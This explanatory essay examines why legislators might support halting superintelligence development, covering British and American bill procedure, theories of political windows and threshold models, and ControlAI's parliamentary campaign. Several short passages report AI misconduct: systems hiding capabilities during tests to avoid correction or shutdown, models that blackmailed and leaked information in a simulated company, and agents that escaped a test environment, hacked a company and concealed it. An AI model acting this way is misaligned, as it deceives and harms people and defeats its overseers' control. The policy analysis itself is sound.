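# Why legislators may support a halt to superintelligence development, and how such political windows open and close

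## What would a halt to superintelligence be, and what can a legislator do about it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within the coming decade, and some scientists, public figures and legislators want to stop them. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). In 2026, members of the British Parliament and the United States Congress brought forward bills to ban superintelligence. Neither has become law.

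Definitions of superintelligence vary, and the wording decides which systems a law would cover. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, defines it as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the American bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar. The bill would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, any that someone could easily modify to do so, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Opponents could argue that this wording already covers products on sale. They could cite *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI models now write most of the code at major AI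 companies.

The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, instead defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that beat every human at mathematics but could do none of this would fall outside the definition.

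### Why some people expect to lose control, and others do not

A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 described two ways people could lose control of AI. In the passive way, people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competitors who automate faster leave them little choice. In the active way, the system itself undermines control. Someone might build it to do that, but it could also happen by accident, if developers train a system towards an objective that captures only part of what they wanted and it pursues a goal nobody intended. If being corrected or switched off would get in the way of that goal, a capable system has a reason to prevent it, for instance by hiding what it can do during tests. In one experiment the briefing cites, researchers gave AI models harmless business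 goals in a simulated company, and some resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

People can usually correct a weak system that behaves like this, because they notice and can outmanoeuvre it, but they might not be able to correct a superintelligent one. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Amodei was less categorical in an essay summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, where he called an AI seizing power plausible but not inevitable and criticised both "doomerism" and complacency.

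Doubters can dispute the argument at several points. Some question whether superintelligence is possible, and others whether it would be uncontrollable. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records both debates as open. Even a system with the skills to evade control might never use them, and the damage would depend on whether it had access to things like weapons or financial systems. In December 2025, technology minister Kanishka Narayan gave the British government's position in an answer, writing that there is "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that ministers must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

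In January 2026, the Lords Library wrote that experts agreed existing systems were not capable of undermining human control. That summer, Rough reports, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. Such behaviour is now hard to dismiss as purely theoretical, though the episode does not show whether a far more capable system is coming or whether better safeguards would contain it.

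### Pauses, bans and weaker measures

A halt is any measure that stops the development of superintelligence, whether temporarily or permanently. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt that ends on a set date or once stated conditions are met. A ban is a halt with no planned end.

Campaigners' labels do not always follow this usage. The Future of Life Institute's statement, which had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026, calls for a "prohibition". But the full wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, allows governments to lift it once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which makes it a moratorium, though possibly a very long one. The American bill would impose both kinds of halt, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI until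 a new federal regulator has rules in place, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders had already tried a less direct route in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI.

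Weaker measures let development continue under conditions. Audits have outside examiners check a company's systems or safety practices. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a system. Emergency shutdown powers let officials order a dangerous system to be shut down. The Lords Library lists several such proposals, including compulsory testing before release, powers for regulators to intervene, internationally coordinated off switches, and legal liability for cloud companies whose hardware runs an AI that has escaped control. One bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 2938, would only set up a federal testing programme to give Congress data for legislation.

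The boundary between the two groups is blurry. A licensing authority that refused every application to build superintelligence would be imposing a halt, and a ban can also restrict present-day research. ControlAI's draft would also criminalise automated AI research and development, which is the route to recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement), and would restrict work that makes AI markedly better at hacking or manipulating people. A legislator who supports that draft is therefore taking a position on work that companies are doing now.

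Supporters of weaker measures argue that legislators can apply them to today's systems, keep most of the benefits of AI, and avoid having to agree on whether superintelligence is possible. Supporters of a halt reply that a shutdown power is of little use against a system that can resist shutdown, and that testing finds the danger only after someone has built the system. The British government has so far leaned towards weaker measures. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to back the ban but left room for targeted national security measures.

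### From attention to law

There are roughly seven steps from when a legislator first hears about superintelligence to when a law stopping its development is in force. A public position here means any commitment a legislator makes under their own name, including a signature, a speech or a vote.

| Step | What the legislator does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the issue | Reads a briefing or meets a scientist, campaigner or constituent | An hour or so that other causes also want |
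| Agreeing in private | Tells a visitor or colleague that the danger seems real | Almost nothing, since nobody can hold them to it |
| Taking a public position | Signs a statement, speaks in a debate or co-sponsors a bill | Possible ridicule, friction with party leaders, words that opponents can quote |
| Sponsoring a bill | Puts their name to a specific text | Staff time, often a scarce slot, and blame for flaws in the drafting |
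| Voting | Goes on record for or against | Possible conflict with party, donors or voters, with no room for ambiguity |
| Enactment | Helps build majorities and win over the government or president | Compromises on the text and favours owed on other bills |
| Enforcement | Funds and supervises whoever applies the law | Years of work after public attention has moved on |

A legislator's support for one step does not reliably predict support for the next, partly because each step is harder to take and partly because it involves agreeing to something different. Sobel wrote in 2026 that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in a coalition organised around ControlAI's campaign. By his description, they recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A member can sincerely hold both views and still vote against a ban that carries prison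 sentences.

In American legislatures, early support for a bill may well influence other legislators, but it does not bind the supporters. Co-sponsorship, in which a member adds their name to a colleague's bill, could be an easy way to send voters a message or a signal to other legislators. *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (Kessler and Krehbiel, 1996) examined when members of the 1993–94 House signed on, and found that the timing fitted the second explanation better. *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures* (Harden) compared co-sponsorship with final votes in the US House and 46 state chambers. It found that members whose voters and party leaders wanted different things were more likely to back a bill early and then change their minds.

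Legislators may be especially likely to break promises to restrain an industry. *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* found that members routinely broke their campaign promises on the environment, and broke the pro-environmental ones much more often than the others. None of this research concerns AI, and members might keep their promises more often on a danger they see as existential than they did on pollution. But a legislator with worried voters and a party leadership that wants AI investment is in much the same position as the members in that study.

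The later steps can fail too. Labour promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and the government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. Rough notes that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. Ministers had obtained powers to make AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, through the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but had not used them. ControlAI's draft would face the same problem if Parliament passed it, because much of it takes effect only when a minister writes the regulations.

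### What a British legislator can do

The main constraint in the House of Commons is time. A standing order gives government business precedence at every sitting, with a few exceptions. Governments can keep this rule because they normally have a majority of MPs, and they want to keep it because they have their own programme to pass. The Commons sets aside thirteen Fridays a session, about 65 hours, for bills from everyone else, according to the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019).

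A private members' bill is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. MPs have three ways to introduce one:

- **Ballot bill.** Twenty MPs win a place in a lottery at the start of the session, and their bills get first call on the Fridays.
- **Ten Minute Rule bill.** An MP speaks for up to ten minutes after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when the chamber is busy, and one opponent may reply at similar length. There is one slot a day, and party whips share the slots out. If nobody objects, the bill goes forward without a vote. The MP does not even need a printed text at this stage.
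- **Presentation bill.** Any MP can introduce one after giving notice, but without a speech or debate.

According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, members introduced 2,516 of these bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 (about 4 percent) became law. Three-quarters of the successful ones were ballot bills, and only five were Ten Minute Rule bills.

Few of the rest were defeated in a vote. Speeches on Fridays have no time limit, so one or two opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends at 2.30pm. Supporters can force a decision only if 100 MPs vote for it, on a day when most are in their constituencies. After 2.30pm a bill can still advance without debate, but a single objection stops it, and the Hansard Society notes that the objection often comes from the government. A bill that requires new public spending also needs a money resolution, which only ministers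 can propose. A bill for a halt with inspectors and a register of computing power would almost certainly need one. Because a bill can fail without most MPs showing where they stand, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much support it has in the Commons.

The more realistic use of such a bill is to put pressure on ministers. In 2018 and 2019 one MP, Christopher Chope, blocked bills on "upskirting" (taking photographs under someone's clothing) and female genital mutilation, and the government then took up both as its own.

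Members can also propose amendments to government bills, which already have time in the schedule, provided the amendment fits the bill's subject. Select committees of MPs can question ministers and publish findings, though they cannot make law. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Commons science and technology committee that she was thinking about "specific areas" for action rather than an all-encompassing AI bill. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, later said the committee would hold Kendall to her commitment to legislate.

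In the House of Lords, whose members do not face election, opponents generally do not block bills by using up the debating time, according to the Hansard Society. But bills that start there rarely get through the Commons, and only five became law between 2010 and 2024. Peers can also ask for a short debate that a minister has to answer. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, used one on 8 January 2026 to ask how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, and called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2026). Such debates end without a vote and are one of the easiest ways to take a public position.

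### What an American legislator can do

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, without a lottery or a limited number of slots, so members introduce thousands. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* counts 19,315 measures introduced in the 2023–24 Congress and 275 completed, or 1.4 percent. That total was unusually low, but the average since 1989 is still only a little over 380 bills per Congress, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024).

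A sponsor's first task is usually to collect co-sponsors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025), the House sets no upper limit on their number, and a co-sponsor can withdraw by announcing it on the floor. A bill that keeps 290 co-sponsors, two-thirds of the House, for 25 legislative days can go on a special calendar from which the Speaker must regularly schedule bills.

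Without that, the bill depends on a committee. Each chamber refers new bills to the committee responsible for the subject; Sanders's data centre bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day he introduced it. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the ones that get a hearing or a vote. Most bills end here, according to no rule other than the chair's choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes what awaits the survivors:

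- In the House, majority party leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor.
- In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators.
- Both chambers must pass the same text.
- The president can veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, which rarely happens.

A bill must also pass within one two-year Congress, or its sponsors have to start again. The sponsors in both countries want an international agreement, and if a halt took the form of a treaty, two-thirds of voting senators would have to approve it.

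As a shortcut, members of Congress often attach unrelated provisions to a bill that has to pass, such as the nearly 1,550-page stopgap spending bill of December 2024. This is easier in the Senate, which has looser rules on amendments than the House. A full ban would stand out in such a bill, but a testing requirement or a short pause might not.

Odds that are low on average can be higher at particular moments. In the 1960s Parliament legalised abortion and decriminalised homosexuality through private members' bills, and in 2019 MPs twice took over time reserved for the government to pass laws against leaving the European Union without a deal. A political window is a short period in which a law that previously could not pass can do so. It can close before supporters have a bill ready or the votes to pass it.

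## What makes a political window open and close?

The best-known answer comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy and published his account in 1984. He argued that three streams of activity run through a political system, mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some conditions as problems. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections, new ministers and shifts in the public mood make leaders more or less willing to act. A law becomes possible when the streams meet, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the window as an often fleeting chance to join them.

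Someone has to connect a proposal to a problem, and Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs are legislators, officials or campaigners who have a proposal ready and look for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that having a proposal ready helps because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

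Officials mainly notice a problem when an indicator they already follow, such as the unemployment rate, gets worse, or when something happens suddenly. No government publishes a monthly figure for the risk of losing control of AI, so sudden events and personal warnings probably matter more for a halt than for a jobs programme.

### How a scandal revived a stalled drug law

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the American drug industry's pricing, patents, research and marketing, as Wilkening recounts in *The price of pills* (2019). The hearings revealed very high profits and misleading advertisements, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962*. Kefauver's bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and, to lower prices, to license their patents to competitors after three years.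 The industry fought it, and in June 1962 other senators on the Judiciary Committee agreed on a much weaker version without him. Kefauver had a detailed proposal, but high prices had not alarmed enough people for it to pass.

Meanwhile the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already used abroad, in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who did not trust the company's safety data. The FDA could reject a drug as unsafe, but if it did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling it. Kelsey kept asking for more data, and Merrell withdrew the application after it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, according to Global Health NOW. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of these birth defects worldwide at more than 10,000.

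Most Americans knew little about this until 15 July 1962, when the Washington Post ran a front-page story about Kelsey's refusal. Merrell had already sent thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors, and around 20,000 patients had taken it in an unregulated trial. President Kennedy warned Americans that the drug might be in their medicine cabinets. Kefauver brought his bill back with new clauses that the FDA had written to prevent a similar disaster. Legislators "saw an opening", according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

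The scandal helped some parts of Kefauver's programme far more than others. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before selling it. They also had to notify the FDA before testing drugs on people and tell doctors about side effects, according to the Cry Wolf Project. The FDA could now enforce manufacturing standards, and a company could no longer start selling a drug just because a deadline had passed. Compulsory patent licensing and direct price controls did not pass, although prices were a large part of why Kefauver had started.

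A senator could defend testing rules by pointing to the injured children, which nobody could do for patent licensing. But even the parts that passed were only loosely related to the disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and Kelsey had kept it off the market using powers the FDA already had. The requirement to prove effectiveness passed largely because it was already in a draft when Congress wanted to act. If an AI disaster opened a window, legislators would probably also use whatever text was ready and seemed related, which could be a testing regime or a liability rule as easily as a halt.

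### Why policy stays still for decades and then changes quickly

Kefauver waited about three years from his first hearing, but some policies barely change for decades. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) tries to explain both these long periods of stability and the sudden changes that end them. It follows eight American issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, using press indexes, congressional records and regulatory data.

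Their explanation starts with a comfortable arrangement in which a small group of companies, agencies and committee members can make policy with little interference, as long as the public admires or ignores the technology. This arrangement depends on the technology's image. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious. Every issue has competing images, but the public tends to focus on one at a time, so the prevailing image can change quickly and fairly completely.

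Critics can then take the issue to a new forum, such as a different committee or a state legislature, where the industry has fewer allies. Hearings there produce more bad news, which interests more politicians. In nuclear power, for example, one agency and one joint committee of Congress dominated policy until several committees and a new regulator took over. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that, according to Baumgartner and Jones, the old arrangement had collapsed by 1974. The accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the industry's decline, came five years later.

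The changes are abrupt partly because attention is scarce. Specialist committees can work on many issues at once, but party leaders and the full chamber can take up only a few. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, this combination of institutions and limited human attention produces both many small adjustments and an occasional large departure from the past.

Campaigners who describe superintelligence as a threat to national security are trying to change how people see the issue and which institutions handle it. If they succeed, defence and intelligence committees might take an interest, and their priorities differ from those of ministers responsible for technology and growth. This approach could also backfire, since people who work on security may decide that the greater danger is a rival state building superintelligence first.

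### What a sudden event does, and for how long

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. Birkland looks for events that are rare, harmful, concentrated in a particular place or group, and known to everyone at once, so that officials have no time to deal with them quietly. Harm in one place attracts more attention than the same harm spread out, which is why a plane crash gets more news coverage than car accidents that do as much harm in total. Two events close together also have more effect than one, because people stop thinking of them as a fluke.

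Birkland expected such events to make the cause of a problem clearer, but later changed his mind. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried simple weapons through airport checkpoints and got past cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress addressed screening and cockpit doors, but the attacks also revived a much wider range of old ideas about aviation security, and the political right had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years. The Act passed well before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004.

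Opponents of new rules can also use an accident to make their case if the damage is ambiguous. Three Mile Island killed nobody and did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry told Congress that its safety systems had worked. Oil companies couldn't make a similar argument after the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, with oil-covered wildlife on television, and their representatives testified less often than before the spill. An AI incident that engineers contained before anyone got hurt would probably resemble Three Mile Island.

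Even a disaster that everyone interprets in the same way holds attention only for a while. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided the rise and fall of public interest into five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups worry about a problem, but most of the public does not.
2. Something dramatic alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them.
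4. Interest falls as people get discouraged, avoid a threatening subject or become bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The issue lingers, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes set up during the alarm usually survive and keep having some effect.

Downs thought public attention faded mainly from problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. Nobody has yet suffered from superintelligence, and many people benefit from the AI industry through its products, jobs or their savings, so concern about superintelligence looks vulnerable to the same decline. But AI keeps producing news, which may hold attention for longer than poverty or public transport did.

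The cycle gives supporters of a halt a reason to hurry. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that organisational activity peaked with public concern or just afterwards, and what governments build then can outlast the concern. Opponents can answer that legislators who act at the height of alarm do not yet understand the costs. Birkland describes groups that want change rushing to link the event to their proposal, while opponents try to slow the process until the costs become clear.

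### Why support can jump

Support inside a legislature can stay tiny for years and then grow very fast, and public attention does not fully explain why. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed that support can grow this way without most members changing their minds, although such a change would also produce it.

His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. For a legislator the risk might be ridicule, and it is harder to ridicule fifty members than one. A legislator's threshold is the number of colleagues who must already support a cause before that legislator will join. If r(t) is the share of members who support the cause in period t, then

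r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where F(r) is the share of members whose threshold is r or lower. Support stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone willing to join at that level of support has already joined.

If a chamber has 100 members, one with each threshold from 0 to 99, all of them eventually support the cause. The member with a threshold of 0 joins alone, which is enough for the member with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the member with a threshold of 2, and so on. If the member with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, support would stop at one, because everyone else would need at least two supporters before joining.

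| Period | Supporters if thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Supporters if thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the two groups as completely different, although they are almost identical. If just one more member of the second chamber became an unconditional supporter, whoever it was, the two supporters would be enough to bring in anyone with a threshold of 2, and support would again climb to 100. A campaign may therefore have good reason to care more about its second sponsor than its fiftieth.

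Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. When the thresholds were bunched closely around the average, at most about six people in 100 ended up joining. Once the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the thresholds are, passed roughly 12.2, the final number jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold was still 25, but enough people now had low thresholds for support to reach the level at which most of the group would join.

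Members also care about some colleagues more than others. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 out of 100 people have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50 percent is holding back. But 15 of this person's 20 friends have joined. If each friend counts double, the person sees 63 supporters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, which is enough to join. In a legislature the friends could be members of the same party, so a cause with supporters in only one party might stall because members of other parties see few friends among them.

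Luck matters too. Granovetter calculated what happens if each group of 100 is drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37 percent of draws, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing starts. In another 14 percent, one person joins and nobody follows. An election could similarly change the result by changing who is in the legislature, even if average opinion in the country stayed the same.

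Legislators' thresholds are hard to measure, and they are fixed in the model, whereas a briefing or an accident could lower them in practice. The model fits signatures and co-sponsorship, which members can add one at a time, better than final votes, which they cast together and often under party instructions. A chain of thresholds would produce an acceleration like the one ControlAI reports in its campaign, but so could a bigger campaign team. Real chambers may also be less sensitive to small gaps between thresholds than the worked example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can reduce this sensitivity, presumably because someone occasionally joins early and fills a gap.

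### Borrowed beliefs and hidden ones

Granovetter did not try to explain thresholds. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) suggests why other people's support matters so much when the subject is a risk. A legislator who knows little about AI may reasonably assume that colleagues who signed a statement know something. The legislator may also want their approval, or want to avoid looking careless if the danger turns out to be real. People also tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each public warning makes the danger easier to think of and so more plausible, which leads to more warnings. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

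Concern for reputation also makes people hide what they think. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a case in which global warming is serious but anyone who says so is treated as a fanatic. People who believe it is serious then keep quiet, which delays the point at which enough of them speak up to make it safe. If many legislators privately worried about superintelligence but feared ridicule, support for a halt would look negligible and then grow suddenly, with hardly any persuasion.

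Sceptics may also keep quiet, or endorse claims they doubt, once concern becomes the respectable view. Kuran and Sunstein think this happened at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to buried chemical waste. In their account, social pressure led people to exaggerate the danger and their support for moving residents out. As open doubt became rarer, the remaining doubters met fewer people who agreed with them and began to wonder whether they had missed something obvious. People who support a policy mainly to avoid criticism may stop supporting it when a vote requires real sacrifices.

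A rapid rise in support is therefore poor evidence about the danger itself. The number of signatures would be the same whether legislators were caught up in a scare or had long been worried but too embarrassed to say so. It would help to know what they say in private, and whether any of the new supporters understand the subject well enough to judge for themselves.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but they want safeguards, including cost-benefit analysis, scientific peer review and more protection for civil servants from public pressure. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticise Sunstein's reliance on expert cost-benefit analysis because arguments about risk are partly disagreements about how people want to live. They want procedures that respect these disagreements while keeping regulation rational.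 Their objection also applies to a halt. Experts can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system, but deciding how much benefit to give up to avoid that risk is not a technical question.

### How windows close

Several things can close a window, and they often come together:

- Attention moves on. News coverage falls when nothing new happens, and the political scientist Danny Hayes, in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), adds that journalists find it hard to build a story around consensus. A proposal with quiet support in every party could suffer from this.
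- Legislators pass a weaker measure that appears to settle the matter. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, violent entertainment, parents and much else. Congress ended up with harsher penalties and money for school security, according to Birkland, partly because the constitution limits what it can do about the rest. For a halt, the equivalent might be an audit requirement. Weak laws can turn out to be useful later, though: the drug law of 1938 had large gaps, but it gave Kelsey the power to refuse.
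- Opponents organise. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often mobilise after an event, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. An established industry usually has lobbyists and lawyers in place already, while new campaigners may still be hiring.
- The costs become visible. A halt is more exposed to this than the 1962 law was. Drug companies could go on selling any product that passed the tests, but a halt would give up whatever benefits superintelligence might bring, for as long as it lasted.
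- The government changes. A new president, minister or committee chair may have no interest in the proposal. The same turnover can of course open a window for a different proposal.

### Can anyone recognise a window in advance?

The main criticism of these theories is that they can be made to fit any outcome. Researchers can say that a window was open if a law passes, and that it closed early, went unused or never opened if the law fails. Cairney writes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017) that researchers like Kingdon's concepts because they are flexible enough to apply almost anywhere, and that this is also their weakness. Birkland calls his own theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that he can tell how much an event focused attention only by watching what happens afterwards, over about two years in his work. Thalidomide looks like such a good example partly because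 people choose it already knowing the outcome.

The best defense of Kingdon's theory is to make smaller claims and check them before the outcome is known. Before a vote, observers can check whether a workable draft exists, whether officials see the issue as a problem, and whether the people who control the timetable want to act. If major laws regularly passed without one of these conditions, Kingdon would be wrong. Researchers can also check whether a condition was missing when a window opened but no law passed. Birkland thinks that someone who knows the event and the people working on the issue can predict part of what follows, starting with a rush of competing explanations and proposals, most of which fail.

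This defence is reasonable, but the theory still only helps people work out what a proposal lacks. It does not predict when a window will open, and a better theory might not either. In Granovetter's model, two chambers with almost the same opinions can end up with one supporter in one and a hundred in the other, and an outsider could not easily tell them apart beforehand.

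## How did a proposed ban reach the British Parliament?

The campaign behind the British bill began by asking for less than a ban. During 2025 ControlAI invited parliamentarians to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It proposed "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" as the remedy, California Insider reported. The list passed 100 names in the week of 11 December 2025. Labour members could sign fairly easily because their party's manifesto had promised binding regulation in nearly the same words. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wanted countries to prohibit superintelligence altogether, but parliamentarians could sign without agreeing to that.

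City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith, both now peers, among the leaders of the push. The technology department replied that existing rules covered AI and could keep up with it. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Alex Sobel blamed "competing priorities" for the government's delay. He asked for regulation that would steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence, which could mean either a licensing regime or a ban.

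### What members asked for in debates

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the topic. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened by asking for a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee devoted to AI. Sixteen people gave speeches, including the minister, and four of them asked for an AI bill (transcript at Parallel Parliament, 2025). Only Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence. His proposal was in effect a moratorium, since it would last until people could understand and control such systems. He thought it would work only if the United States and China joined.

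Many MPs in the debate were worried about AI, but very few called for a halt. Most backbenchers had about three minutes to speak, and many spent them on harms their constituents already face, such as fraud, deepfakes and chatbots that give children dangerous advice. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described the AI copy of himself that he had offered to constituents and then shut down. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, thought it naive at best to expect hostile states to follow international rules on AI. Kanishka Narayan, replying as minister, preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use and would not predict any legislation.

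The Lords went further in their debate of 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax asked ministers to say publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Goldsmith also wanted a prohibition until someone knew how to control such systems. He noted that the most advanced AI depends on chips that are made with a small supply of specialised machines and housed in very large data centres, and asked whether those centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. Baroness Cass agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said, but feared there might be less time to act than the five years he had allowed.

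Other speakers shared the worry but wanted a different response. Baroness Kidron was concerned that Britain would come to depend on American companies whose systems the state could neither inspect nor abandon. Baroness Harding wanted an inquiry like Mary Warnock's on human embryology in 1982–84. Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted 40 years. It shows that a country can set a rule before the technology arrives, but it also let research continue up to the limit, so people who oppose a halt can cite it too.

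Lord Leong, replying for the government, doubted that one AI bill could cover everything. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether regulating only the use of AI let its developers escape regulation. Leong answered that the government was still working with others to work out the level at which to regulate.

Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before the minister did. Going by the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2026), five backed a moratorium or had signed a call for one, and the other five doubted or opposed it. The supporters came from several parts of the House: Hunt, two Liberal Democrats, the Bishop of Hereford, and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

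They disagreed mainly about whether a moratorium would work. Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s, and argued that no military power would want to lose control of its own systems. Hunt and Foster cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. She preferred to make companies report what they were doing. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), called a moratorium unenforceable and suggested that ministers consult on giving the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, legal power to examine companies' models.

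Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the most detailed case against a moratorium. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and large plants that other countries can watch, and North Korea built them anyway. Markham thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would hold back the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. Goldsmith's point about chips and data centres partly answers this, because a project that needs huge numbers of both is hard to hide. It would be easier to hide if developers learned to do the same work with less hardware. Markham's objection applies more directly to a bill that would start with Britain alone than to the international moratorium Hunt had asked for.

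Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She described the institute's tests of more than 30 models and its work with other countries, and said she could not speculate about legislation. On 3 February, Leong told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By then ministers were willing to discuss superintelligence as a real possibility, but they made no commitments about it. Fairfax, Hunt and Foster had all thanked ControlAI for its support, so the debates are only weak evidence that concern was spreading on its own.

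### The emergency shutdown amendment

In March 2026 Sobel proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports more than 10 supporters from several parties, out of 650 MPs.

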